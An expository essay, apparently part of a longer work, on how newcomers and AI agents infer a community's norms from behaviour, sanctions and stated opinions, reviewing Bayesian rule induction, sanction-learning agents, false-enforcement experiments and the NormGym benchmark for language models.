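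A community that preserves disagreement must still make decisions. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) accepts that some matters, such as a shared safety policy, require people to agree on one answer. The office has one set of speakers, so it also needs one rule. It can adopt Rule B and record that three colleagues don't back it, and why.

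## Inferring norms from what people do

Few offices keep a record of their rules and of who opposes them, and a newcomer can't always ask, but she can watch what people do. Behaviour is evidence of a norm only when it departs from what the person would otherwise do. Most behaviour doesn't, because people mostly do what suits them. A colleague who eats lunch at noon, for example, may just be hungry.

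### A detour around a lawn

Suppose the shortest way from a gate to a library crosses a lawn, and a newcomer assigns a prior probability of 0.1 to there being a rule against crossing it. A person walks around the lawn with probability 0.95 if the rule exists, but only 0.1 if it doesn't, because the detour takes longer. Each detour the newcomer sees multiplies the odds of the rule by 0.95/0.1, or 9.5.

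| What the newcomer sees | Odds of the rule | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| One detour | 9.5 to 9 | 0.51 |
| Two independent detours | 90.25 to 9 | 0.91 |
| Two detours, then someone crosses | 5 to 9 | 0.36 |

The detours have to be independent, because if the second person was only following the first, the probability stays at 0.51. A single crossing divides the odds by 18, because in this example people who know of a rule rarely break it.

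The calculation depends most on how people would behave without a rule. If it has rained and 80% of people would avoid the wet grass anyway, two detours raise the probability that a rule exists only to 0.14. The newcomer therefore has to know what people want and what obstacles they face before she can learn anything from their behaviour. Even then, she doesn't learn where and when the rule applies. It might cover all grass or only this lawn, and it might end once the new seed has grown.

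Programs have used the same idea for some time. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists earlier methods that infer that an action is prohibited when it is missing where an observer would expect it.

### Bayesian rule induction

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, extended this calculation to many rules at once. They started from a Markov game, in which several agents' actions change a shared environment and earn rewards. Their "norm-augmented" version adds a set of possible norms, each of which classifies an agent's past behaviour as compliant or not. Each agent has beliefs about which norms nearly everyone follows, and breaking a norm lowers its utility in proportion to the strength of its belief in that norm.

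In the simulated world, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. Apples grow back faster near other apples and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has a territory that nothing physically protects, and one of three roles: cleaner, farmer or "egalitarian".

The program starts with 68 candidate rules (31 prohibitions and 37 obligations), generated from conditions such as who owns a piece of land and how dirty the river is. One prohibition forbids moving onto someone else's land where there is an apple. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when more than 30% of the river is dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. Each candidate starts with a probability of 0.05.

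For each candidate rule, the learner works out how the other agents would plan if it held, then compares those plans with what they do. It assumes that agents choose an action with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value, so they usually choose the more valuable action but sometimes choose a worse one.

In a simplified case, an agent can take a neighbour's apple, worth 1, or walk past it, worth 0. Without a rule against taking apples, it walks past with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. With the rule, a penalty of 1 for breaking it cancels the apple's value, so the probability is 0.5. Each apple left alone therefore multiplies the odds that the rule exists by about 1.86, and ten such observations raise the probability of the rule from 0.05 to 0.96.

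Two shortcuts make the calculation manageable. The learner assumes that all other agents already know the norms, so it doesn't have to work out what they believe. It also updates its belief in each rule as if that rule were the only one. The 68 rules could form about 3 × 10²⁰ sets, far too many to compare, but this shortcut requires only 68 separate updates.

The learner then has to act on rules it isn't sure of. Under "thresholding", it follows every rule whose probability is at least 0.95. Under "sampling", it draws a set of rules at random according to their probabilities, follows them for 10 or 15 steps and draws again, so it follows a rule with a probability of 0.3 about 30% of the time. Thresholding suits cases where violations have serious consequences, while sampling lets agents try out rules that may not exist yet.

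### What the agents learned

In the first experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents, one in each role, who all followed the same five norms. The researchers ran each condition 13 times. The learner acquired most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits by trial and error need millions. On average, the learner found 83% of the norms in force.

The learner also accepted many rules that nobody was following. Only 32% of the rules it accepted were real, which implies roughly four real norms and nine false ones. More observation made this worse, as the share had fallen from 47% after a quarter of the time. Some false rules overlapped with real ones. If agents clean the river when it is 30% dirty, they also appear to follow a rule about cleaning it at 40%, and a program that updates each rule separately can't discount one because the other already explains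 the behaviour. Other false rules came from circumstances. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so agents hardly ever moved while it was more than 55% dirty, and the learner concluded that moving was forbidden at those levels.

The learner made the opposite error with the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. Farmers had to chase cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the learner's average belief in this norm ended at only 0.4. A person would probably have noticed the chase and inferred the duty from the effort.

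When the experienced agents followed the norms, the group collected more apples and far fewer fields dried out. Most of the benefit seems to have come from cleaning the river, since the rule against picking apples where few remained had little effect.

### How norms persist without sanctions

Norms persist in these experiments without any agent punishing another, because agents who believe in a rule follow it and newcomers take their behaviour as evidence that the rule exists. Once the newcomers believe in the rule, they follow it too, and their behaviour becomes evidence for the next generation.

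Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested whether norms persist in a group of six agents with limited lifespans. Three knew the norms at the start, and a novice replaced each agent that died. The prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because each applied to a single role, so novices saw few examples of it. The agents also resampled which norms to follow every ten steps and often abandoned a duty halfway through.

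Norms can begin when agents infer them from each other's behaviour. Three learning agents with no established norms tried out rules, observed each other and usually converged on a shared set. Many of these rules were pointless, and one of the ten most frequent forbade moving while facing east. An agent that follows a mistaken guess about the norms gives the others evidence for it, much as hearsay can turn one person's remark into a norm.

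Whether a norm persists in this way depends on the penalty that the experiments' designers attached to violations. People may know a rule and still break it when nobody is looking, so the experiments explain how a community retains its knowledge of a norm better than they explain why its members obey it. The researchers argue that motivation matters less for machines, because designers can often build in the motivation to comply.

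### Later methods

*Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) applies the same principle to agents in healthcare, which infer norms from behaviour that doesn't seem to benefit the person doing it. The method also adjusts belief in a norm according to how well it appears to work. This could help in choosing a rule to adopt, but it is risky when working out which rules a community already follows, because a useful rule may not be in force.

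A fixed list of 68 candidates can't cover many everyday procedures. *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (Yu and Thompson, 2026) instead represented norms as short computer programs. Pairs of people repeatedly chose parking spaces at the same time. They paid a high price if they chose the same space and got a discount if they chose different spaces of the same colour. One pair's rule was to find the cheapest space whose colour appeared at least twice, use that space and the next cheapest of the same colour, and take turns getting the cheaper one.

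A language model wrote candidate programs from each pair's messages and first block of choices, and the researchers tested these on the second block. The best program for each pair matched 66% of the later choices on average, compared with 4.5% for random choice. Trained people also wrote programs for some of the pairs, and these matched 56%. Predicting new behaviour is a good test of an inferred rule, but this method doesn't learn from behaviour alone, since the pairs had discussed their strategies in the messages.

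Language models are much worse at learning norms from behaviour that no one explains. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed models in simulated communities with 50 arbitrary norms, such as queuing in a zigzag, which the models could not have known beforehand. A model spent 200 steps among other agents, seeing their moves and a red mark on anyone who broke the norm. It then had to complete new tasks without breaking the norm itself, which Claude Opus 5 did in 55.3% of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was working out the norm, not following it.

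The models learned hardly anything from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must stay more than six squares away from members of other social groups. It observed other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but dropped the rule only after its own move drew a penalty for a different reason. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, or on both observation and their own mistakes. The best human result for each norm averaged 88%, which overstates what a typical person would achieve.

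Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on some norms and tested it on others of the same type. Its success rate rose from zero to 13.7% at best, but its beliefs still barely changed in response to what other agents did. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner does much better with this kind of evidence, partly because it starts with a list of possible rules and an accurate model of what the other agents want.

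### The cost of finding a rule that fits every record

Another approach starts from records of behaviour that someone has labelled as good or bad. In *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) studied how hard it is to find a norm that fits such records. Each record is a sequence of states, and its label indicates whether the system met its objective, such as avoiding collisions. A norm consists of a condition that triggers it, a state that it prohibits or requires, and a deadline. It fits if every bad record violates it and no good record does.

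They proved that finding such a norm is NP-complete. Checking a proposed norm is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. If the records contain n different states, the condition, the prohibited state and the deadline can each correspond to any of 2ⁿ sets of states. This gives 8ⁿ possible prohibitions, or about a billion for ten states and 10¹⁸ for twenty.

The same result holds for minimal revision, which looks for the smallest change to an existing norm that makes it fit the records. Keeping the change small doesn't make the search easy in general, though a community might prefer a small change because its members already know and accept most of the rule.

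In practice, a program can still solve many cases, as with the search for rules that everyone accepts. Designers can limit the number of conditions or settle for a good rule that may not be the best one. Allowing a few misclassified records is sensible because people make mistakes. However, it doesn't remove the worst-case difficulty, since a perfect fit is the case in which no errors are allowed.

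Sometimes no norm fits the records. Suppose a van in a loading bay causes no trouble if it stays for one minute but blocks a delivery if it stays for two. If the records show only "van in bay" once or twice, followed by the same events, no norm of this form can separate the two cases, because it can't depend on the number of repetitions. Recording how long the van has been there would make it possible to distinguish them.

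The labels also determine what kind of rule the method finds. If they show which journeys ended in a collision, the method finds a rule that separates safe journeys from dangerous ones. Drivers may not know or accept this rule. To find a community's own norm, someone would need to label the records according to what its members consider a violation, which requires knowing their opinions.

### Why practice and opinion come apart

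Even a perfect summary of what people do can differ from what they think people should do. Habit is the simplest reason. Colleagues may sit in the same chairs at every meeting without minding if someone else takes one. In a further test on eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly, Li and colleagues gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit that nobody enforced. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, although its performance got worse for two of the eight. It could see which behaviour drew penalties, whereas an observer who saw only the agents' movements would have had much less evidence.

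Convenience can produce the same pattern, as when people avoid a lawn because it is wet. Shared incentives are harder to detect, because each person's best choice depends on everyone else's. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026), a tutorial on collective change, describes a game in which people gain by making the same choice as their neighbours. Matching a neighbour is worth 1 under the old practice and 1 + α under a better one. Someone with three neighbours who keep the old practice and two who have switched gains 3 by keeping it and 2(1 + α) by switching. They gain more by switching only if α is more than 0.5, so they would keep the old practice even if the new one were 40% better for everyone. All six people might say they prefer the new practice while most of them keep to the old one.

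In pluralistic ignorance, by contrast, people obey a rule that they wrongly believe others support. As Willer, Kuwabara and Macy recount in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009), Prentice and Miller found in 1993 that most students were privately less comfortable with excessive drinking than they believed other students were. Students who keep quiet about their discomfort reinforce this mistaken belief in others.

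An observer who relies on conduct can be badly misled about whether people want the norms they follow. Suppose everyone at a firm stays until seven, giving up two hours they would rather spend at home. This sacrifice is strong evidence of a norm, and each further evening makes the observer more confident. She would be right that the employees feel bound to stay, but however many evenings she watched, she would not learn that almost none of them wants the rule.

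### Enforcing a norm that one rejects

A norm that rests only on a mistake about other people's views could collapse once someone points out the mistake. It is more stable if people also enforce it. In a simulation by Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), a very small share of true believers could start a wave of conformity in which people who privately rejected a norm punished others for breaking it. The explanation is that people who conform under pressure worry about looking insincere, so they criticise dissenters to look like believers.

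Willer and colleagues tested this in three experiments. In the first, 52 students tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine from the same bottle, one of which contained vinegar. Each student saw ratings from four other, computer-simulated tasters. All four rated one of the two untainted wines far below the other, and even below the one with vinegar. After the student gave a rating, a fifth simulated taster disagreed with the group by rating the two untainted wines equally.

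The students then graded the other tasters' ability, half of them publicly and half anonymously. Of the 51 students whose data survived a computer crash, 27 had followed the group in rating the second wine below the identical first one. These conformists graded the dissenter below the tasters who agreed with the group when grading publicly, but above them when grading anonymously. Students who had not conformed preferred the dissenter in both conditions.

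Some of the 27 students may have been giving their real opinion. Another 11 rated the second wine above the first, so people can disagree about identical wines without any pressure. But such random differences don't explain why the grades conformists gave the dissenter depended on whether anyone would see the grades.

The second experiment replaced the wine with a deliberately unintelligible text attributed to a Harvard professor. On a scale where A is 4 and D is 1, students who rated the text privately gave it an average of 1.56, while those who rated it publicly after four favourable reviews gave it 2.73. Of the 76 students, 60 also graded the other reviewers. Conformists again favoured those who had praised the text over the lone critic, and this preference was significantly stronger when their grades were public.

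In the third experiment, 45 students guessed the private opinion of someone who had publicly praised the same text. Their average guess was 7.73 out of 10 if that person had also given a critic a low grade, and 6.31 if the person had graded everyone equally. Punishing a dissenter therefore makes people look more sincere, which can lead others to overestimate support for the norm.

These were small experiments with students who had no lasting ties to each other, and criticising a dissenter had no consequences for them. Judging wine is also quite different from obeying a rule about behaviour, as Willer and colleagues acknowledge. In a pilot with 18 people, participants didn't go along when the group praised the wine with vinegar, so false enforcement may require some doubt about who is right. The experiments show that people can enforce a view they reject, but not how many real norms depend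 on such enforcement.

### Which rule is the community's norm

Suppose employees who leave work at five get cold looks from colleagues who would love to leave at five themselves. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. On this definition, staying later is the norm, even if employees privately object to it. A newcomer needs to know this norm to get along with her colleagues.

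The argument for using private opinion is that a rule nobody wants poorly represents the community. If a program wrote "employees must stay until seven" into a handbook, it would officially endorse the mistaken belief that keeps everyone at their desks. Such a rule may also poorly predict future behaviour. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2017), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, found that Donald Trump's rise in popularity and election victory made people more willing to express xenophobic views in public. They argue that norms can unravel quickly when new public information changes what people think others believe. Their example also suggests that private opinion is not always better than the norm that restrains it.

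When people mainly need to coordinate, what others do is itself a reason to do the same. Someone walking down a corridor should keep to the side that others use, whether or not they would have chosen it. But practice is a poor basis for deciding what anyone must do, because it includes habits that nobody would defend.

The enforced rule is the best answer for a newcomer who asks what the norm is, because it determines how people will respond to her. Private opinion matters more for a group deciding which rules to keep. An observer may be able to learn something about private opinion by comparing what people do in front of others with what they do unobserved, as Willer and colleagues did with the grades. If employees go home at five whenever their colleagues are away, they probably stay later on other days because their colleagues would notice if they left. A confidential survey would check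 this more directly. If it confirmed the pattern, the handbook could record that the firm expects people to stay until seven and that most of them would prefer not to have this rule.

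## Learning from praise and sanction, compared with learning from opinions

At the firm where everyone stays until seven, a newcomer leaves at five and gets cold looks from her colleagues. She learns about the rule from their reaction and doesn't have to guess whether they stay out of duty, habit or convenience.

Reactions can in principle reveal whether an act is impermissible, obligatory or optional. If members penalise an act, it is impermissible, and if they penalise people for not doing it, it is obligatory. If people sometimes do it and sometimes don't, and those who would object to a violation react to neither, it is probably optional. Praise is less informative. When colleagues thank someone for making coffee, making coffee is clearly permissible, but it could be either a duty or a favour. Most research on sanctions concerns punishment.

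### Working out which act drew the penalty

The computer scientists Savarimuthu and Cranefield developed an early method for inferring norms from sanctions. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* presents the version for prohibitions and tests it in a simulated park where visitors sometimes drop litter. An observing program records what everyone does. From past experience, it can recognise some events, such as yelling, as sanctions, but it has to work out what provoked them. When it detects a sanction, it uses association rule mining, a data-mining technique, to search the record for events that tend to come before sanctions. These events become candidate norms, which must pass a verification step before the program accepts them.

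The search needs to cover more than the moments before a sanction. Suppose 100 people visit the park. Forty eat something, ten of those forty drop litter, and eight of those ten are the only people scolded. Eating and littering both come before every scolding, so those moments alone can't show which one was sanctioned. But only 20% of the people who ate were scolded, compared with 80% of those who littered, so littering is the far better explanation.

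Obligations are harder to learn because the offence is a failure to act. In this version of the example, a waiter yells at a customer who has ordered, eaten, paid and left. The customer failed to do countless things, including sing. The observer can narrow these down by looking at customers the waiter didn't yell at. They didn't sing either, but they did leave a tip, which suggests that the offence was failing to tip.

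The program can also drop a norm from its list when it no longer finds evidence of sanctions. This is sensible when a community has given up the rule, but a rule that everybody obeys produces no such evidence either, as with Morales's traffic norms. If nobody has littered in a park for months, the program may delete the norm against littering and then litter there.

### Comments that moderators removed

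Online communities keep a better record of sanctions than parks do. In 2018, Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues published a study of more than 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 of the largest communities on Reddit over ten months. For each community, they trained a program to predict which comments its moderators would remove, then compared the predictions to find which kinds of comments moderators removed across communities.

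The study found that some norms held across most of the site, some in groups of similar communities, and some in only a few places. The widely shared norms included bans on racist abuse and personal attacks. This is a large amount of evidence about real people, whereas most experiments on learning from sanctions use simulated ones. It also shows that a newcomer to one community can learn something from how other communities punish.

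But a removal is a moderator's decision, and moderators are a tiny minority of a community's members. Abusing or criticising moderators was among the widely punished offences. Members might well agree with that rule, but we can't tell from the removals, because the moderators who enforce it are also the people it protects. The record also leaves out comments that members never post because they know they would be unacceptable.

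### An agent that punishes what its group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn a norm from sanctions and then help to enforce it. The agents play in a simulated world, where they can hit any nearby player with a "zapping" beam. One zap freezes the victim for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards takes ten points from the victim and removes it from the game for a while.

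Whenever an agent has another in range and is able to zap, the program records what that agent saw and did. A zap counts as disapproval, and anything else counts as approval. All agents share these records. Each trains its own classifier, a neural network that estimates from a picture of the scene how likely the group is to punish the agent in view. Training reduces a penalty for wrong predictions. When a zap occurred, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gave it, so a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30.

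Each agent also gets a bonus for zapping someone when its classifier gives a score of at least 0.5, and loses points for zapping when the score is lower. In most of the experiments, the loss was twice the bonus. This scoring gives the agents a built-in incentive to punish as the group does. They need no built-in incentive to comply, because being zapped is enough of a deterrent.

A score above 0.5 means that a behaviour draws more punishment than average, not that half the group would punish it. This is because zaps are rare, and the researchers gave zaps and non-zaps equal total weight in training. If 3% of all opportunities end in a zap, but 6% do for agents who have just eaten, the score for having just eaten is about 0.67. The agents would treat it as an offence, although 94% of the opportunities to punish it passed without a zap. This very weak standard of agreement explains why small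 early patterns can grow into norms.

In one of the two test games, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Berries of a colour grow faster the more of that colour there is, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. All the agents would also rather eat than plant. In the other game, agents have to agree which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

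The researchers ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times. In both games, agents with the classifier coordinated better and earned more than ordinary learning agents. The total number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the gain must have come from which agents they punished rather than from punishing less.

Some groups settled on planting blue berries, although no agent preferred them to red or green. Blue had become more common by chance, and the agents learned to punish those who didn't plant it. A survey of the agents' preferences would have found support split between red and green, with none for blue, while the record of sanctions would have shown that the group enforced planting blue. The example is artificial, but it shows that the two kinds of evidence can suggest different norms even if every answer and sanction is accurate.

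Suppressing an offence also removes the evidence the classifier learned from. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps. When they let it continue, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. They couldn't establish why, but the classifier may have lost the ability to classify behaviour that no longer occurred, which let the behaviour return. Freezing the classifier avoids the problem, but the agent can't learn a new norm afterwards.

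Two further limits matter for real communities. The agents changed colour according to what they had last planted, cleaned or eaten, so a single picture was enough to identify an offender, whereas most human offences leave no such mark. Also, agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves did better than ordinary agents but worse than those with access to every sanction.

### Rules whose purpose nobody knows

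Enforcement can pass on knowledge that the enforcers lack. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes groups in Latin America who add ash to the pot when they cook maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents a serious disease, but the cooks generally explain it only as tradition.

The researchers simulated a similar situation. One kind of berry was poisonous, but it took effect 100 steps after being eaten, so the cause was hard to discover. In some groups, any agent that ate the berry appeared to the others in a different colour. An agent that punished a marked agent gained a net 15 points, and the offender lost 35. An agent that punished an innocent one lost 20. Agents benefited from this taboo because they could avoid the berry without knowing what it did.

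Surprisingly, adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, made the agents learn faster and more reliably to punish violations and to comply. It also led to better outcomes in the middle stages of learning. This is probably because a group with more rules sees more violations, so its members have more chances to learn how punishment works.

A newcomer who learns only from sanctions, though, can't tell which of the two taboos protects her health, so she can't judge which would be safe to relax. Asking the members might help if they know the reasons, but the cooks who add ash could only confirm the rule, not explain it.

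### Punishing, telling and hinting

*Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) distinguishes sanctions from two other reactions to behaviour, tells and hints. In its example, Becka visits a café with symptoms of COVID-19. Alice reports her, and Becka has to go into quarantine, which is a sanction. Charlie warns her that she will end up in quarantine if she walks around while ill, which is a tell. David is cold towards her, which is a hint. Becka has to infer what he means, and she might infer wrongly, since his mood may have nothing to do with her.

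A tell is close to normative testimony, but it also contains information about enforcement, namely what will happen to someone who breaks the rule.

The comparison used a simulated pandemic with 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start. The initial norm prohibited infected agents from visiting public places. In every society except the one without communication, agents could force others into quarantine. Three of the societies replaced some of these sanctions with a softer reaction, with the total amount of communication kept equal. The table shows the averages over 20 runs.

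| Society | Healthy | Dead | Vaccinated | Infected agents at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 46% | 41% | 82% | 61% |
| Sanctions only | 78% | 20% | 37% | 96% |
| Sanctions and expressed emotions | 67% | 29% | 33% | 95% |
| Sanctions and tells | 76% | 21% | 35% | 95% |
| Sanctions and hints | 98% | 2% | 94% | 99% |

Tzeng and colleagues conclude that hints help norms to emerge faster and leave agents more satisfied. The society with hints clearly did best, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hinting. A hint had an immediate emotional effect half as strong as a sanction's, and also served as a warning with 30% of a sanction's strength. A tell was only a warning, with 50% of a sanction's strength. Hints were therefore the stronger signal by design. The society with expressed emotions had the emotional effect without the warning, and fared worse than the one with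 sanctions alone. Hints may have helped because they combined an emotional effect with a warning, and a tell in an angry voice might have worked equally well.

The initial norm also explains little of the difference in deaths. Infected agents stayed at home almost as often in the other three societies with sanctions as in the society with hints. That society differed mainly in vaccination, which no rule required.

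The simulation also removed the main weakness of hints, which is that they can be hard to interpret. In an office, a cold look could mean disapproval, a headache or a bad phone call. In the simulation, all communication was honest and agents could interpret it.

### Learning fifty arbitrary norms

These experiments used small learning programs built for one simulated world. NormGym, the 2026 benchmark, tested general-purpose language models, which had to work out arbitrary norms from other agents' behaviour and penalties. Its 50 norms belong to four families. Access norms restrict where agents may go, procedure norms restrict how or when they may move, coordination norms prescribe the shape of a queue, and allocation norms determine who gets which seat, door or space.

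The newcomer learns for 200 steps in a simulated café with 6 to 10 agents. It then carries its written conclusion into new tests, where it must reach a destination and leave. The direct route always breaks the norm, so it can't comply by luck. A test counts as a joint success only if the newcomer achieves both goals without violating the norm. The table shows joint success in the café, where the newcomer had learned the norm.

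| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| Best human result per norm (25 norms) | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% |

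The norms carried over fairly well to unfamiliar settings such as a bank or a library, where Opus 5 still succeeded in 51.3% of tests. The four smaller models that Li and colleagues tested hardly ever succeeded in any setting.

The human figure may overstate typical performance by a wide margin. Fifty participants each tried two of 25 norms, or about four attempts per norm, and the researchers counted only the best. If all attempts were equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 41% would be enough for at least one of four to succeed 88% of the time. A typical participant would then score below Opus 5. Li and colleagues present the figure as a check that the tasks are solvable, not as an estimate of average ability.

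The stronger models' stated beliefs about the norm improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking norms and receiving penalties. The models learned less from other agents' violations than from their own, and hardly anything from others' compliance.

The design may partly explain this pattern. At each step, a model received a written record of its last ten steps and of up to five earlier steps for which it was penalised. The record included the model's own penalties, but other agents' penalties appeared only as red crosses in the picture of the current step, so the model lost that information unless it wrote it down. People in the same position would probably remember seeing someone else penalised. The design explains the failure to learn from compliance less well, because the record did list where the other agents had been.

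The models also inferred norms that didn't exist. Of the rules in Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% were spurious, such as bans on entering areas that were in fact permitted, and 29% restated the instructions. An agent that avoids a permitted area draws no penalty, so a spurious prohibition often does no visible harm, and the agent may never receive evidence that the rule doesn't exist.

A conventional learning program did much worse. Li and colleagues trained one for a million steps on each norm. Without penalties for collisions and violations, it completed all its tasks in the café but had a joint success rate of only 6.7%. With penalties, joint success rose to 8.0%, but task completion fell to 10.7%. The program waited on more than half of its steps, apparently because standing still was seldom penalized.

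Li and colleagues also compared four exercises for fine-tuning their small model, which never succeeded before training. They trained it on 33 norms and tested it on 17 others.

| Training exercise | Score on the exercise, before and after | Joint success on new norms |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% to 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a compliant action | 26.0% to 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% to 79.9% | 0.0% |
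| Choose actions and judge moves | 39.7% to 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model got much better at every exercise, but this barely helped when it had to discover a norm for itself. Even the best result was about seven successes in 51 tests. Li and colleagues note that a larger model might respond differently to training, and that their communities are simpler than real ones. Each has a single norm that never changes, every violation draws an immediate public penalty, and the members follow scripts.

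Members of these communities never express opinions, so NormGym did not test learning from what members say. In the closest condition, GPT-5.6 Sol was given the exact rule at the start, which more than doubled its success rate. This suggests that a correct statement of a rule can help a great deal. But a member might have said only "don't stand there", and the model would then have had to infer which area the rule covered.

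### Where each kind of evidence fails

Sanctions are a poor guide to rules that people rarely break. Suppose the colleagues in an office have 20 chances a day to take someone else's lunch from the fridge. They do so once in every 1,000 chances, and the victim complains half the time. A newcomer would wait 100 working days on average to hear a complaint. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by including at least one agent that ignored the norm in every learning phase. A newcomer to a real community can't count on seeing a rule-breaker, and the rules people break least often may be the ones they care about most. Asking colleagues whether it's acceptable to take someone else's lunch takes a few seconds, and a newcomer can also ask about situations that have never arisen.

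Learning a norm by breaking it does more harm, to the learner or to others, than learning it by watching or asking. In NormGym, one violation cancelled the reward for both goals. A care-home robot that learned which rooms are private by entering them would mostly harm the residents. Watching others get into trouble does less harm but is slower. Asking usually does the least harm, though some norms restrict the question itself. In an office where people don't discuss pay, a newcomer comes close to breaking the rule just by asking whether she may ask a colleague about his salary.

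People are less likely to fake sanctions than opinions, because punishing someone takes effort or risks a quarrel. Those who punish anyway probably care about something, but it may not be the norm. The students in Willer and colleagues' experiments rated a dissenter lower in public than in private. In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, agents also zapped rivals to get to the berries first, and the classifier could not distinguish these attacks from sincere disapproval. A confidential survey removes most of the reasons to pretend, which an observer of public sanctions can't do.

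A statement usually identifies the act that the speaker objects to, but a frown doesn't. Suppose a newcomer plays music while eating fish in a colleague's usual seat, and the colleague frowns. The offence could be any one of the three acts or any combination of them, which makes seven possible explanations. To narrow them down, she needs further cases in which the acts occur separately. A statement such as "we don't play music here" identifies the act but leaves out when and how loudly. Once she knows that music is the issue, reactions to a quiet radio and a loud one can show her what volume is acceptable.

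The people who punish are rarely a representative sample of a community. If a manager scolds interns for arriving late but says nothing to senior staff, a program could infer that punctuality is obligatory only for interns. It might be right about how the office works but wrong about what most of its members think. A surveyor can choose whom to ask and correct for underrepresented groups, but nobody can correct a record of sanctions for objections that people were too junior to make.

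People who punish can also be mistaken about the facts. In Tzeng and colleagues' simulation, a healthy agent looked ill 20% of the time, and a mildly ill one looked ill 70% of the time. If 10 of 100 visitors to a café were mildly ill, observers would suspect 7 of them and 18 of the 90 healthy visitors. Most of the disapproval would fall on people who had done nothing wrong, and a learner might conclude that the café has a rule against visiting at all.

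Either opinions or sanctions may be the first to reveal that a norm has changed. A survey can show that opinion has turned against a rule before anyone dares to break it, but it describes one moment, and someone has to pay to repeat it. Sanctions keep occurring and cost little to record. A learner can detect a new prohibition from them as soon as somebody enforces it, but takes much longer to detect the end of an old one, because the learner has to see people break the rule without consequences.

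### Whether a norm is a belief or a response

These practical differences reflect a dispute about what the learner is trying to find. Olson and Forbus want it to grasp people's normative beliefs as well as their outward reactions, since people don't always scold others for acts they think wrong. In their view, sanctions and statements are both evidence of what people believe.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast treat norms as public. In the framework that Köster and colleagues take from their work, a normative order consists of a classification, which labels acts as punishable or not, and a way of enforcing it. The two can be separate, as in medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the rules and private individuals enforced them voluntarily. Hadfield is a co-author of both the study of silly rules and NormGym, which adopts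 the same definition, under which an opinion that nobody enforced would not be a norm.

This public view explains how a group can maintain a rule that no member wants, such as planting blue berries. It also explains compliance without assuming much about the members' minds. They don't have to understand what a rule is, as long as they avoid what others punish. This makes the view attractive for simple programs, whose "beliefs" may be hard to identify.

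Olson and Forbus's view explains cases that the public view has to leave out. A colleague can think it wrong to take printer paper home, feel guilty about doing it, and yet never mention it when others do. People can also criticise their group for punishing the wrong things. Knowing people's beliefs also helps in new situations. A newcomer who knows that her colleagues dislike music because it disrupts phone calls can predict how they would react to a noisy fan, even though nobody has brought one in yet.

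The views conflict directly over how to recognise a sanction. A driver who honks may be scolding another driver or warning of danger, and an observer seems to need some idea of what the first driver thinks to tell which. Vinitsky and colleagues discuss this example and accept that people normally work out the intention from the context. But they argue that a driver who mistakes a warning for a rebuke may still feel punished, and that what matters is how the overall pattern of honking changes the way people drive. This is a good answer for predicting traffic, but it is less convincing as an account of the drivers' norms, because drivers who learned to avoid doing anything that drew a warning honk would be following a rule that nobody had laid down or meant to enforce.

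A learner can use both kinds of evidence, and each helps interpret the other. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 50% chance that her office has a rule against music. A colleague tells her that music isn't allowed. She thinks a colleague is four times as likely to say this if the rule exists as if it doesn't, so her estimate rises to 80%. She then hears someone play music on three occasions, and nobody objects.

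| Share of violations that draw a reaction | Chance of three silences if the rule exists | Probability of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.22 | 46% |
| 10% | 0.73 | 74% |
| 0% | 1.00 | 80% |

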